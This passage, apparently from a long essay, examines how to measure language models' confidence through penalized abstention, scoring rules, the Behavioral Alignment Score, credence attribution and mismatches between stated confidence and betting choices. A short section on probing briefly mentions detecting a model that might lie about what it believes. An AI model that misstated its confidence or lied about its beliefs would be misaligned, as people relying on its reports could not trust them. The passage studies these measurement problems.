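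An evaluator can offer a model a bet without mentioning gambling, by taking points away for wrong answers and giving zero points for "I don't know". Choosing to answer rather than decline is then a bet that the answer is right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scheme that lets the evaluator choose the break-even threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's credence in its answer is p, the expected score from answering is

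$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive if p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold. The table shows the expected scores at three thresholds.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at credence 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

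A model with a credence of 0.8 should answer at the two lower thresholds and decline at 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

Some exams for people work this way, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, but most benchmarks for language models don't. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine grade answers as right or wrong, which amounts to a threshold of zero and so rewards guessing. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than it gives a fair answer with made-up details.

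Earlier tests had also penalized errors, but few told the model how large the penalty was. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to penalize errors and to state both the threshold and the penalty in the prompt. Without a stated penalty, whether it is better for a model to answer more often or abstain more often depends on the penalty one assumes. Once the prompt states it, the best policy at any threshold is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds that threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this policy behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for it by running the same questions at several thresholds and counting right and wrong answers at each.

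A researcher can also use the thresholds to estimate a model's credence. If the model answers a question at a threshold of 0.75 and declines it at 0.9, its choices imply a credence between the two. Narrowing that range takes more prompts than asking for a number once. If the model answers at 0.9 but declines at 0.75, its choices don't imply any credence.

The proposed wording instructs the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and gives the penalty as the reason. A model could follow this instruction even if the penalty had no effect on it. To test whether the stakes influence the model, an evaluator would have to state the penalty and leave out the instruction.

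### Adding up bets to score a probability

Bets and stated probabilities are closely related, because a scoring rule can be a sum of bets. Suppose an evaluator offers ten tickets that each pay $1 if the answer is right, priced at 5 cents, 15 cents and so on up to 95 cents. A system with a credence of 0.8 should buy the eight that cost less than 80 cents. They cost $3.20 altogether, so the system gains $4.80 if right and loses $3.20 if wrong, for an expected gain of $3.20.

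The evaluator could instead ask the system for a probability and use it to decide which tickets to buy on the system's behalf. If the system exaggerates and states 1, she also buys the tickets at 85 and 95 cents, which have expected losses of 5 and 15 cents. If it states 0.6, she leaves out the tickets at 65 and 75 cents, which have expected gains of 15 and 5 cents. Either misreport lowers the system's total expected gain to $3.00.

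With a ticket at every price from 0 to 1, the sums become integrals. Each ticket with price t wins 1 − t or loses t, and the evaluator buys all those with t below the stated probability r. The total gain is

$$\int_0^r (1-t)\,dt=r-\frac{r^2}{2}\ \text{ if right,}\qquad -\int_0^r t\,dt=-\frac{r^2}{2}\ \text{ if wrong}$$

The Brier loss is (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong. The total gain is half of 1 − (1 − r)² if the answer is right and half of 0 − r² if it is wrong. Averaged over a test, it is half the difference between the accuracy and the Brier score. Accuracy is fixed for a given set of answers, so ranking systems by total gain gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score.

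The evaluator can use Kalai and colleagues' stakes instead, so that each bet wins 1 or loses t/(1 − t). The break-even thresholds are the same as before, but the totals are different:

$$r\ \text{ if right,}\qquad r+\ln(1-r)\ \text{ if wrong}$$

The logarithm comes from rewriting t/(1 − t) as 1/(1 − t) − 1 before integrating. The two scores differ only in the size of the bets. At a threshold of 0.9, the Brier bet wins 0.1 or loses 0.9, while the Kalai bet wins 1 or loses 9. The Brier score in effect shrinks the Kalai bets as the threshold rises.

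| Stated probability | Brier bets, right | Brier bets, wrong | Kalai bets, right | Kalai bets, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.495 | −0.405 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | −0.490 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 0.9999 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 1.00 | −8.21 |

Stating one's actual credence gives the best expected score under both rules, for the same reason as with the ten tickets. Stating a higher number adds bets with an expected loss, and stating a lower one leaves out bets with an expected gain. This holds however the evaluator weights the thresholds, as long as each gets some weight.

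### The Behavioral Alignment Score

In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) sum Kalai bets to measure stated confidence, and call the result the Behavioral Alignment Score. They imagine a user who acts on an answer if its stated confidence is at least t, and average her gains over all values of t. A model that always declines scores 0, and one that is always correct and certain would score 1. Models A, B and C from the last section would score 0.34, 0.50 and 0.41, which ranks them in the same order as the Brier score.

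The Brier score and BAS can disagree when a model is often wrong. Suppose one model gives a confidence of 0.999 for both a right answer and a wrong one, while another gives 0.001 for both. Both models have a Brier score of about 0.5. But the overconfident model has a BAS of −2.45, while the underconfident one has a BAS just above zero because its user hardly ever acts on its answers.

Wu and colleagues asked 12 models for an answer and a confidence level on questions from SimpleQA, MedQA and AIME. MedQA has multiple-choice questions like those in American medical licensing exams, and AIME is an American mathematics competition. The table gives results for six of the models.

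| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA BAS | MedQA accuracy | MedQA BAS | AIME accuracy | AIME BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | −0.48 | 92.1% | 0.76 | 66.7% | 0.45 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | −0.66 | 91.0% | 0.74 | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | −1.30 | 91.3% | 0.70 | 11.7% | −5.06 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | −1.26 | 84.8% | 0.57 | 30.0% | −1.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 84.0% | 0.57 | 8.3% | −3.81 |
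| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 80.8% | 0.39 | 15.0% | −6.52 |

All 12 models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so a user who trusted their stated confidence would have done worse, on average across the thresholds, than one who ignored every answer. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy there and almost the same expected calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%), but Llama's BAS was far lower because it gave more of its wrong answers with near-certainty. All 12 models are now well behind the leading ones.

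The good results on MedQA reflect accuracy more than self-assessment. A model that is right with frequency a and always states a as its confidence has an expected BAS of a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a). For GPT-4o's accuracy on MedQA, this gives 0.70, the same as GPT-4o's actual score. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly better than its own constant-confidence baseline (0.72), and Phi-4 scored worse (0.49). On AIME, GPT-oss-120b scored much better than a constant-confidence baseline, with 0.57 against 0.40.

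The remedies that Wu and colleagues tested also look less effective when compared with stating the same confidence for every answer. Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities raised Llama's SimpleQA score from −2.97 to −0.25. Correcting its stated confidence with a curve fitted to 1,000 other questions raised it to 0.024, but stating 19.4% every time would have scored about 0.020. The correction therefore produced something close to another Model A, as Kaddour and colleagues' correction did.

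A few extreme errors can dominate BAS, as they can the logarithmic score. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and colleagues treat 100% confidence as 99.99%, which makes the loss for a wrong answer at that level 8.21. More than half of that loss comes from thresholds above 0.99, where the penalty for a wrong answer is over 99 times the reward for a right one. Few users face such stakes when they ask a trivia question, but a hospital might face them in its own decisions. Wu and colleagues also offer versions that weight high thresholds more heavily. Under the most demanding version, GPT-4o's score on AIME falls from −5.06 to −13.6. BAS was highly correlated with the logarithmic score in their data, so its main advantage is probably that a user can see which decisions it represents.

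The Behavioral Alignment Score measures what a user would have gained by betting on the confidence that models stated. Wu and colleagues never offered the models a bet, so the score doesn't measure how models behave, despite its name. A model might well bet differently than its stated confidence implies. Later experiments have compared models' choices with their stated confidence directly.

### Why a choice may not reveal a credence

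Ramsey called the betting method fundamentally sound but listed several faults in it, including that an extra dollar is worth less to people the more money they have. Suppose each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to a person, and she considers a bet that wins $1 or loses $4. If she has $1,000, she should accept at almost any credence above 0.80. If she has only $5, she needs a credence of 0.90. At 0.85 she would refuse because she has so little money, and an evaluator might mistake her refusal for doubt.

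De Finetti dealt with this by keeping the stakes small. Economists have a more elaborate remedy, the binarized scoring rule, which rewards people with a chance to win a fixed prize. A better score raises only the chance of winning, so the value of extra money no longer matters. In theory, anyone who prefers winning to losing should then report honestly, however cautious they are about money.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, using events whose probabilities participants could work out from what the experimenters had told them. People who received detailed information about the incentives reported those probabilities less truthfully than people who didn't, and their errors tended towards the middle of the scale. When Danz and colleagues let people choose directly among the rewards the rule offers, most didn't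 choose the one that gave them the best chance of the prize.

The arithmetic of the Brier score makes this less surprising. If someone with a credence of 0.8 states 0.7, her loss is 0.05 higher if she is right and 0.15 lower if she is wrong. Her expected loss rises by only 0.01, and the bad outcome becomes much less bad. Under a proper scoring rule, stating one's true credence minimizes expected loss, but often by so little that people hedge. Language models might not hedge in the same way, but an evaluator who tells a model how she will score its confidence should also test it without that information.

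A language model may have no stake in the outcome. A person who loses $4 has $4 less to spend, but a model that loses $4 in a prompt has only received text about dollars. For measurement, the model's choices must respond to the stakes as a bettor's would, and an evaluator can test this by changing the penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model, declined more often as the instructed threshold rose. However, it gave its own confidence too little weight, since a one-point rise in confidence offset only about two-thirds of a point of threshold. With no instructed threshold, it was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was 38.6%. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, that cutoff is right if a wrong answer loses 0.63 points for every point a right answer earns, though nobody had mentioned such a penalty.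 An evaluator who assumed a different penalty would have misread the model's choices.

Developers can also give the points real effects by training a model on them. Training under a penalty of 9 favours models that decline when they are less than 90% likely to be right, whether or not points matter to a model in any deeper sense. But the trained model may keep this habit in conversations where the stakes are different, and its choices will then reflect its training more than the current bet.

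Offering a bet can also change the belief it is meant to measure. Ramsey compared this to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it, which disturbs the field. Kant's man who backs down at ten ducats may be an example. The offer can also be evidence, since a stranger who bets heavily that Soul doesn't come from Chicago may know something the other bettor doesn't. De Finetti's method reduces this problem by having people name a price before they learn which side of the bet they will get. Setting the stakes at random, and telling people so, also reduces it. A model might still take a heavy penalty as a hint that the question is a trick.

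Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that asking a model about its confidence can change what it does next. They asked three models 187 yes-or-no questions about causes, then asked them to think again. When told only to think again carefully, Mistral Large 2 kept 13% of its answers. It kept 98% when the researchers had first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always ask models to double-check. The explanation accounts for some of the difference, but not necessarily all of it. Using separate conversations would stop one measurement from affecting the next, though each question could still affect its own answer.

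Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised a more basic objection in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They deny that a credence is a disposition to bet in a certain way. They imagine a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain he sees is Everest but is indifferent among all possible outcomes, so no bet appeals to him more than any other. If such a monk is possible, he has credences that his preferences don't express, so credences can't simply be betting dispositions.

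A defender of bets can accept all this and still use them. The height of the mercury in a working thermometer is good evidence of temperature, even though it isn't temperature itself. Bets are likewise good evidence of confidence, provided the bettor wants to win and has no stronger motive for choosing otherwise. But if a language model had credences and, like the monk, was indifferent to every outcome, its choices would be no evidence of them, and asking it for a probability might be the only way to find out what they were.

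### People who backed their own odds

Bets also can't make anyone well calibrated. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to answer general-knowledge questions and give the odds that each answer was right. The participants were far too confident. Answers given at odds of a million to one should almost never have been wrong, but several in every hundred were.

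The researchers then offered a game to see whether people meant these odds. For each answer to which a participant had given odds of 50 to 1 or more, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag with 100 white chips and two red ones, and put it back. The participant would pay $1 for each of these answers that was wrong and receive $1 for each red chip. A red chip comes up about once in 51 draws, so the game favours anyone whose odds are accurate.

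Most of the people who received the offer agreed to play, although the game was a bad one for them. Someone who was wrong on 10% of these answers would lose 10 cents per answer and get back about 2 cents. Their willingness to bet therefore showed only that they believed their own odds. Similarly, if a model accepted every bet implied by its stated confidence, an evaluator would know that its words and choices agreed, but she would still have to check its answers to learn how often it was right.

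### Asking a model for fair odds

An evaluator could combine bets with stated confidence by asking a model to name the odds itself. In late 2024, Pawitan and Holmes asked three models for fair betting odds on their answers to the questions about causes. They used a version of de Finetti's device, telling each model that a person could either bet $1 at the odds it named or force it to take the other side.

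GPT-4o gave odds of 1 to 1 for 55% of its answers. Taken literally, these odds mean a 50% chance of being right, but it got 67% of the questions right and had given a confidence score of 95 or more to 40% of its answers. When the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked only for the fair odds, the share at 1 to 1 rose to 81%. When they then asked GPT-4o to reconsider its answers, it kept 96% of them, more than one would expect if it had been guessing.

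GPT-4-turbo gave even odds for 22% of its answers and lower odds for the rest. On a yes-or-no question, odds below even make no sense as a report of confidence, because a model that assigns "yes" a probability below 50% should answer "no". GPT-4-turbo may have been giving the odds against its answers, as a bookmaker would. Mistral Large 2 gave even odds only 2% of the time and nearly always gave higher odds.

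Pawitan and Holmes therefore inverted all odds below 1 before comparing the models. Odds above 2 to 1 then made up 17% of GPT-4o's replies, 78% of GPT-4-turbo's and 95% of Mistral's, although the three models were about equally accurate. The odds from GPT-4-turbo and Mistral had no significant association with either accuracy or the confidence score. GPT-4o's odds did have such an association, even though many of its replies were 1 to 1.

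These models are several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It is also weak evidence about their confidence, because they seem to have misunderstood the request. "Fair odds" can suggest an even bet, and people disagree about whether "4 to 1" means odds for or against. An evaluator can avoid both problems by stating the amounts to win and lose and asking the model only whether it accepts the bet, as Barkan and colleagues did with their programming contracts.

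## The doubt that language models have credences to report

An evaluator who asks a model for a probability or offers it a bet hopes to learn its credence. Proper scoring rules and bets both assume that the model has one. If it has none, it isn't clear what an honest report of its confidence would be.

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally. They consider it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have credences, the usual measurements may fail to track them, in which case most published statements about a model's confidence are false.

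For the first claim, Keeling and Street consider two ways in which "the model is 75% sure" might be shorthand for something else. It might describe only the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. But researchers also say how confident models are in claims about films or medicine, which aren't claims about the next word. Or it might describe only a useful number that someone has extracted from the model. Keeling and Street reply that many researchers say they want models to be honest as well as calibrated. Lin and colleagues, for example, pointed out that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, a worry that makes sense only if the model could have some confidence of its own to be honest about. This is good evidence of what those researchers mean, but a hospital that only wants a number matching the error rate can use the same words without meaning them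 literally.

The second claim depends on what a credence is. Many economists treat credences as mathematical constructs that summarize a person's choices. Keeling and Street think that researchers who study language models mean something stronger, the same kind of mental state that people have, which helps to cause behaviour. A model could have such states only if they can exist in a computer as well as in a brain, though the model wouldn't have to be conscious.

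Keeling and Street set aside a model's own reports as evidence that it has credences, because models are trained to write as people do, and people write about how sure they are. They find it more promising to argue that credences best explain what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated place with commands such as "move left", then describe the layout. It may have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may have learned statistical patterns in text that are good enough for the task. Researchers have also used a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true. The model must therefore contain information about truth, but Keeling and Street point out that this information needn't take the form of belief. In principle, desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth would allow the same predictions.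 Even if the information does take the form of belief, it needn't come in degrees, as credences do.

### From the next word to a proposition

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities are about text, so they shouldn't be read as credences, which are about whether something is true. After "Many people wrongly think that the capital of Australia is", a good model should give "Sydney" a high probability, although Sydney isn't the capital. After "David Soul was born in", it might give "Chicago", where he was born, a low probability because a year could just as easily come next.

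Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, try to build a credence out of these probabilities. They start by asking the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim. Their first definition takes the credence in p to be the probability that the next token is "yes". They reject it because a model can also agree by answering "yeah" or "indeed", so the figure is too low. Their second definition adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing. This is still too low, because the model might avoid the question, for instance by replying that an AI language model can't discuss such matters. Their final definition leaves out every reply that neither agrees nor disagrees:

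$$\text{credence in } p = \frac{A}{A+D}$$

Here A is the total probability of agreeing and D is the total probability of disagreeing. Suppose a model is asked whether Soul comes from Chicago, and it assigns a probability of 0.54 to "yes", 0.18 to other ways of agreeing, 0.08 to all ways of disagreeing and 0.20 to everything else. The first definition gives a credence of 0.54, the second 0.72 and the third 0.90.

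Keeling and Street reject this kind of ratio too, because it leaves out replies such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the claim. Hofweber and colleagues exclude these hedges deliberately. They think a model's hedges ought to match its credence, and want to measure the two separately to check whether they do. But then a model that gives 0.09 to "yes", 0.01 to "no" and 0.90 to "I'm not sure" also gets a credence of 0.90 in the claim. Including the hedges would avoid this, but Keeling and Street observe that there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Different wordings of the question, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight ...", can also produce different probabilities for the same claim.

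The ratio also assumes that the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief, unlike other representations, is defective when it is false. Someone who is not a head chef makes a mistake if he believes he is one, but not if he only imagines it. By this standard, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because a false representation is not defective if it helps the model predict the text. They think that further training for truthfulness can change this by giving the model's internal states a new purpose. They acknowledge the difficulty that human raters can reward only what they themselves take to be true.

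Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a representation inside a model should meet to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should be well informed about.
- Coherence: its values for logically related claims fit together.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
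- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

They argue that a single condition can mislead. A dictionary, for example, is accurate without believing anything. These conditions are easier to test than the purpose of an internal state, and they let an evaluator compare the available measurements.

### Four measurements and what else they might measure

One method measures confidence by the probability a model assigns to its answer. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. For each letter, they used the highest probability among its versions, such as "B" and "b", then divided the chosen option's figure by the total for all the options. This method needs access to the model's output probabilities and works best with short answers.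 It may measure how likely the answer is in a text of that kind, or a preference for certain letters or wordings. For the question "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", the answer "School" got a token probability of 0.99, but when the researchers asked how certain the answer was, the reply corresponded to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both figures are reasonable if the first is about which option the question-setter wanted and the second is about where some unknown person met a friend.

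Across five sets of questions, the correlation between the two figures averaged about 0.4 for GPT-4 and was close to zero for the original GPT-3. These models are long out of date, but the result is an early sign that the two methods don't simply measure the same quantity.

A second method is Kadavath and colleagues' P(True), the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked to judge a proposed answer. It needs the same access as the first method and an extra prompt, but it avoids splitting the probability among different wordings of the answer. However, Wang and Stengel-Eskin suspect that it measures a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt suggests. It may instead measure a general preference for the word "True".

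The third, answer consistency, needs no access to probabilities. The evaluator puts the same question to the model perhaps 100 times, in separate conversations, and counts how often each answer comes up. If 95 of the replies are "Chicago", she infers a credence of about 0.95. She needs enough replies for a stable figure and a way to decide when differently worded answers mean the same thing.

The count also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The model first computes a score for each token, and its probability is then

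$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where x_k is the score of token k and T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "Chicago" 80% of the time and "Boston" 20%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, so "Chicago" comes up 94% of the time. Doubling it reduces them to 2 to 1, or 67%. Many systems also let the user discard unlikely tokens. If the user keeps only the most likely tokens that together exceed a probability of 0.7, "Chicago" comes up every time. The evaluator has changed nothing inside the model, so these figures can't all be its credence.

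Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, which is typically the value used in training, and discarding no tokens. That removes the distortion, but they still see no explanation of why the frequency of an answer should equal a credence. A person who is 80% sure that Soul comes from Chicago will say "Chicago" every time, because it is her best guess. A model asked for a composite number may give many different answers while being certain that each one is right.

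They raise a similar objection to stated confidence. Since the model picks its words partly at random, a single reply of "95%" is one of several it might have given. This seems the least serious of their objections, because people's reports also vary somewhat, and an evaluator can ask repeatedly and see whether the replies cluster.

The fourth method, probing, examines the model's internal processes. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* explains that these processes don't obviously resemble human thought, and that probing is a possible way round this. A probe is a small separate model. To build one, researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false, run the language model on each and record its activations (the numbers it computes internally). They train the probe to predict from these numbers which sentences are true, then test it on new sentences.

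A probe needs access to the activations and a set of labelled sentences. It doesn't depend on what the model writes, which is an advantage if the model might lie. (Hofweber and colleagues concede that their ratio fails for a model that answers contrary to what it believes.) But the probe may detect something that merely correlates with truth in the training sentences, such as how familiar a sentence is or whether most people would accept it. And the language model may never use the information the probe finds. To check this, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the model's answers change.

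### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Coherence is easier to test than the other conditions because an evaluator doesn't need to know the right answers. One reason to want coherence, given in the last section, is that someone with incoherent prices can be made to lose money. Hofweber and colleagues use another, from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.6. The squared errors for the two add up to 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. If the model had stated 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the totals would have been 0.405 and 0.605, which are lower in both cases. Joyce proved that any incoherent set of credences has some coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the facts are, so a system that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent.

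In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two systems in September 2026. TypeSafe's Jev answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an open language model, which they ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Each of the 160 test items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For 100 items, the system judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 60, it judged whether passages from medical research support the answer yes, the answer no or neither.

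For each label, they asked in separate requests whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked once per item which label was right. The first two questions gave 480 pairs whose probabilities should add up to 1. For Qwen, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, which Hofweber and colleagues suggest may be a good enough approximation to their ratio. They also asked Qwen to state probabilities.

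| Result on the 480 pairs | Jev | Qwen, next token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Both probabilities above 0.5 | 31 pairs | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Both probabilities below 0.5 | 1 pair | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |

By the next-token measure, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. When the label was "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), it gave an average probability of 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it didn't. Leaving out double-negative labels, such as "not contradiction", raised the average distance from 0.293 to 0.385, so confusion over double negatives doesn't explain this.

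Jev did much better but wasn't coherent either. When asked about the three labels separately, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. Repeating identical requests showed that random variation would account for a distance of only about 0.013 on the pairs. Li and colleagues didn't test paraphrases of each question, so some of the rest of the distance may come from sensitivity to wording. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and for "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060 on average.

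Qwen's two sets of results are the most informative for the dispute about credences. Its next-token probabilities were too low in total, and its stated probabilities were too high. If Qwen has one credence in each statement, at least one of these methods isn't measuring it. This directly supports Keeling and Street's third claim. It is weaker evidence against the existence of credences, because two faulty methods can give different results even when there is a real credence to measure. Hofweber and colleagues also point out that people contradict one another, so a model that learned faithfully from their text might be inconsistent for that reason.

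The study covers one language model, and others may do better. In a comparison with human judges that Li and colleagues cite, GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. Coherent probabilities can still be uninformative, since a system that gave every label a probability of one-third and every negation two-thirds would pass all Li and colleagues' tests.

### How wording changes an update

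Beliefs should also respond to evidence. If the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but rain is less likely if there is a water festival nearby. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used up to 240 such everyday situations. Each had a conclusion, one new sentence that people had judged to strengthen it and one they had judged to weaken it. Models gave the probability of the conclusion with and without the new sentence, in separate conversations. The prompt introduced the sentence with "Here is something else you learned" half the time and with "Someone said that" the other half.

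Jhang tested 15 configurations (models with particular settings). With the "learned" wording, all 15 moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. With the "someone said" wording, 13 of them moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model.

A smaller update isn't a fault in itself, since hearsay is weaker evidence than fact. But the details are harder to defend. For gpt-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, the share of updates in the wrong direction rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. OLMo-2, a small open model, cut its average response to strengthening sentences from 14.4 points to 4.7 while responding to weakening ones just as much as before. Somebody who distrusted the speaker would be expected to discount both kinds. (Jhang made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs confirming.)

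The form of the question had a larger effect on some models than the hearsay did. Jhang asked for five estimates with weights instead of one probability, and took their weighted average. Answers of 5% or below, or 95% or above, became much rarer. But the average update also shrank, although the evidence was the same.

| Model | Average update, one estimate | Average update, five estimates | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates |
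|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 points | 10.7 points | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 points | 6.3 points | 42.0% | 4.9% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 points | 22.8 points | 25.2% | 14.4% |

One method's estimate of how much the new sentence changed OLMo-2's confidence is three times as large as the other's. For gpt-6.1-sol, the two methods nearly agree. This fits the idea that stronger models have something more stable for the methods to measure, although the models also differ in their developers, training and how Jhang ran them. The study can't show whether any update was the right size, because the people who judged the sentences gave only a direction.

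Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test the idea of a stable quantity more directly. They infer a single number from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that predictability generally rises with capability. This is the strongest support so far for attributing credences to current models. But it doesn't establish Keeling and Street's second claim, because a description can predict behaviour well without picking out a mental state that causes it.

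### People are incoherent too

In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic dialogue on a statistics blog, a speaker tries to talk about a language model's probabilities. An audience member objects that these may not behave like real probabilities, and the speaker replies that the probabilities people give often violate the axioms of probability too. The speaker then suggests the terms "belief-like representation", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability representations", and the audience objects to each.

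The speaker has a point. Psychologists have found that people's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more exhaustive possibilities add up to more than 1. Jev's total of 1.14 fits that pattern. Nobody concludes from this that people have no degrees of belief, so incoherence alone can't show that models have none. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, argues that attributing beliefs still requires some standard of rationality, because strange enough beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. People don't fully meet that standard either, but it makes the attribution specific enough to test.

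The comparison with people has limits. Qwen's next-token probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71 on average, the opposite of the human pattern. We also have other reasons to attribute beliefs to people, including long experience of predicting what they will do. So the reply rebuts a quick argument against model credences but gives little support for them.

An evaluator may not need a language model to have credences. Hofweber and colleagues remark that we can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow has no knowledge of it. Similarly, a score that has been well calibrated on past questions is useful on others like them, whether or not it expresses a belief. Even a proper scoring rule can work in training if the model has no credences, because the rule favours whatever outputs match the frequency of right answers.

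Whether there is a belief behind the score matters more when the evaluator wants to go beyond what she has tested. She can't call a model dishonest for stating 0.9 unless it has a different level of confidence that it is concealing. If there is no belief, she also has less reason to expect the score to stay the same when the wording changes, or to predict whether the model will act on its answer or ask for help. A credence would connect all of these, since the same state would underlie both the report and the choice. Without evidence of such a state, a hospital that has checked a model's stated confidence on the hospital's own questions would have to check the model's choices separately.

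## Whether stated confidence matches what models do

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found that models' choices often don't fit the probabilities they state. They call a mismatch between the confidence elicited from a model and the confidence its choices imply an action-belief gap. If there were never a gap, an evaluator could ask the model for a probability, which is quicker than observing its choices, and work out from it which bets the model would take, when it would look something up and when it would decline to answer. A model can be badly calibrated and still have no gap, like the people in Fischhoff and colleagues' experiment who backed their own odds.

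Some experiments on the gap between stated confidence and behavior measure how sure a model is of its own answer, then test whether it stands by that answer. Others give the model a decision that depends on an event in the world, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The first kind bears more directly on the model's reliability, but the second is often closer to a real bet.

### Bets on future events

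Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). All seven date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so they are now several generations old.

The researchers first checked that the models could bet sensibly on the toss of a fair coin. They gave each model $100 and described a market that put the probability of heads at 0.25 or 0.75. At 0.25, a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 25 cents and is worth 50. A model told to maximize its expected winnings should therefore bet all $100 on heads. If the goal is to maximize the expected logarithm of its money, which makes large losses count for more, the best bet is a smaller share of the $100. For a bettor with credence p, when the market price m is lower than p, that share is

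$$\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

For the coin, this is one-third, or about $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made exactly the right bet every time. Only Gemma ever chose the wrong side.

The main test used 366 questions about future events from Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers measured each model's confidence, then separately showed it the crowd's forecast as a market price and asked it to bet, with instructions to form its own estimate first.

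Models often bet against the side their measured confidence favoured. No model bet on the favoured side more than 79% of the time under any combination of goal and confidence measure, and the GPT models were among those that usually bet on the other side. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than betting nothing would have been. Still, each model mostly chose the same side under both goals (a correlation of about 0.9), so something fairly stable was guiding its bets.

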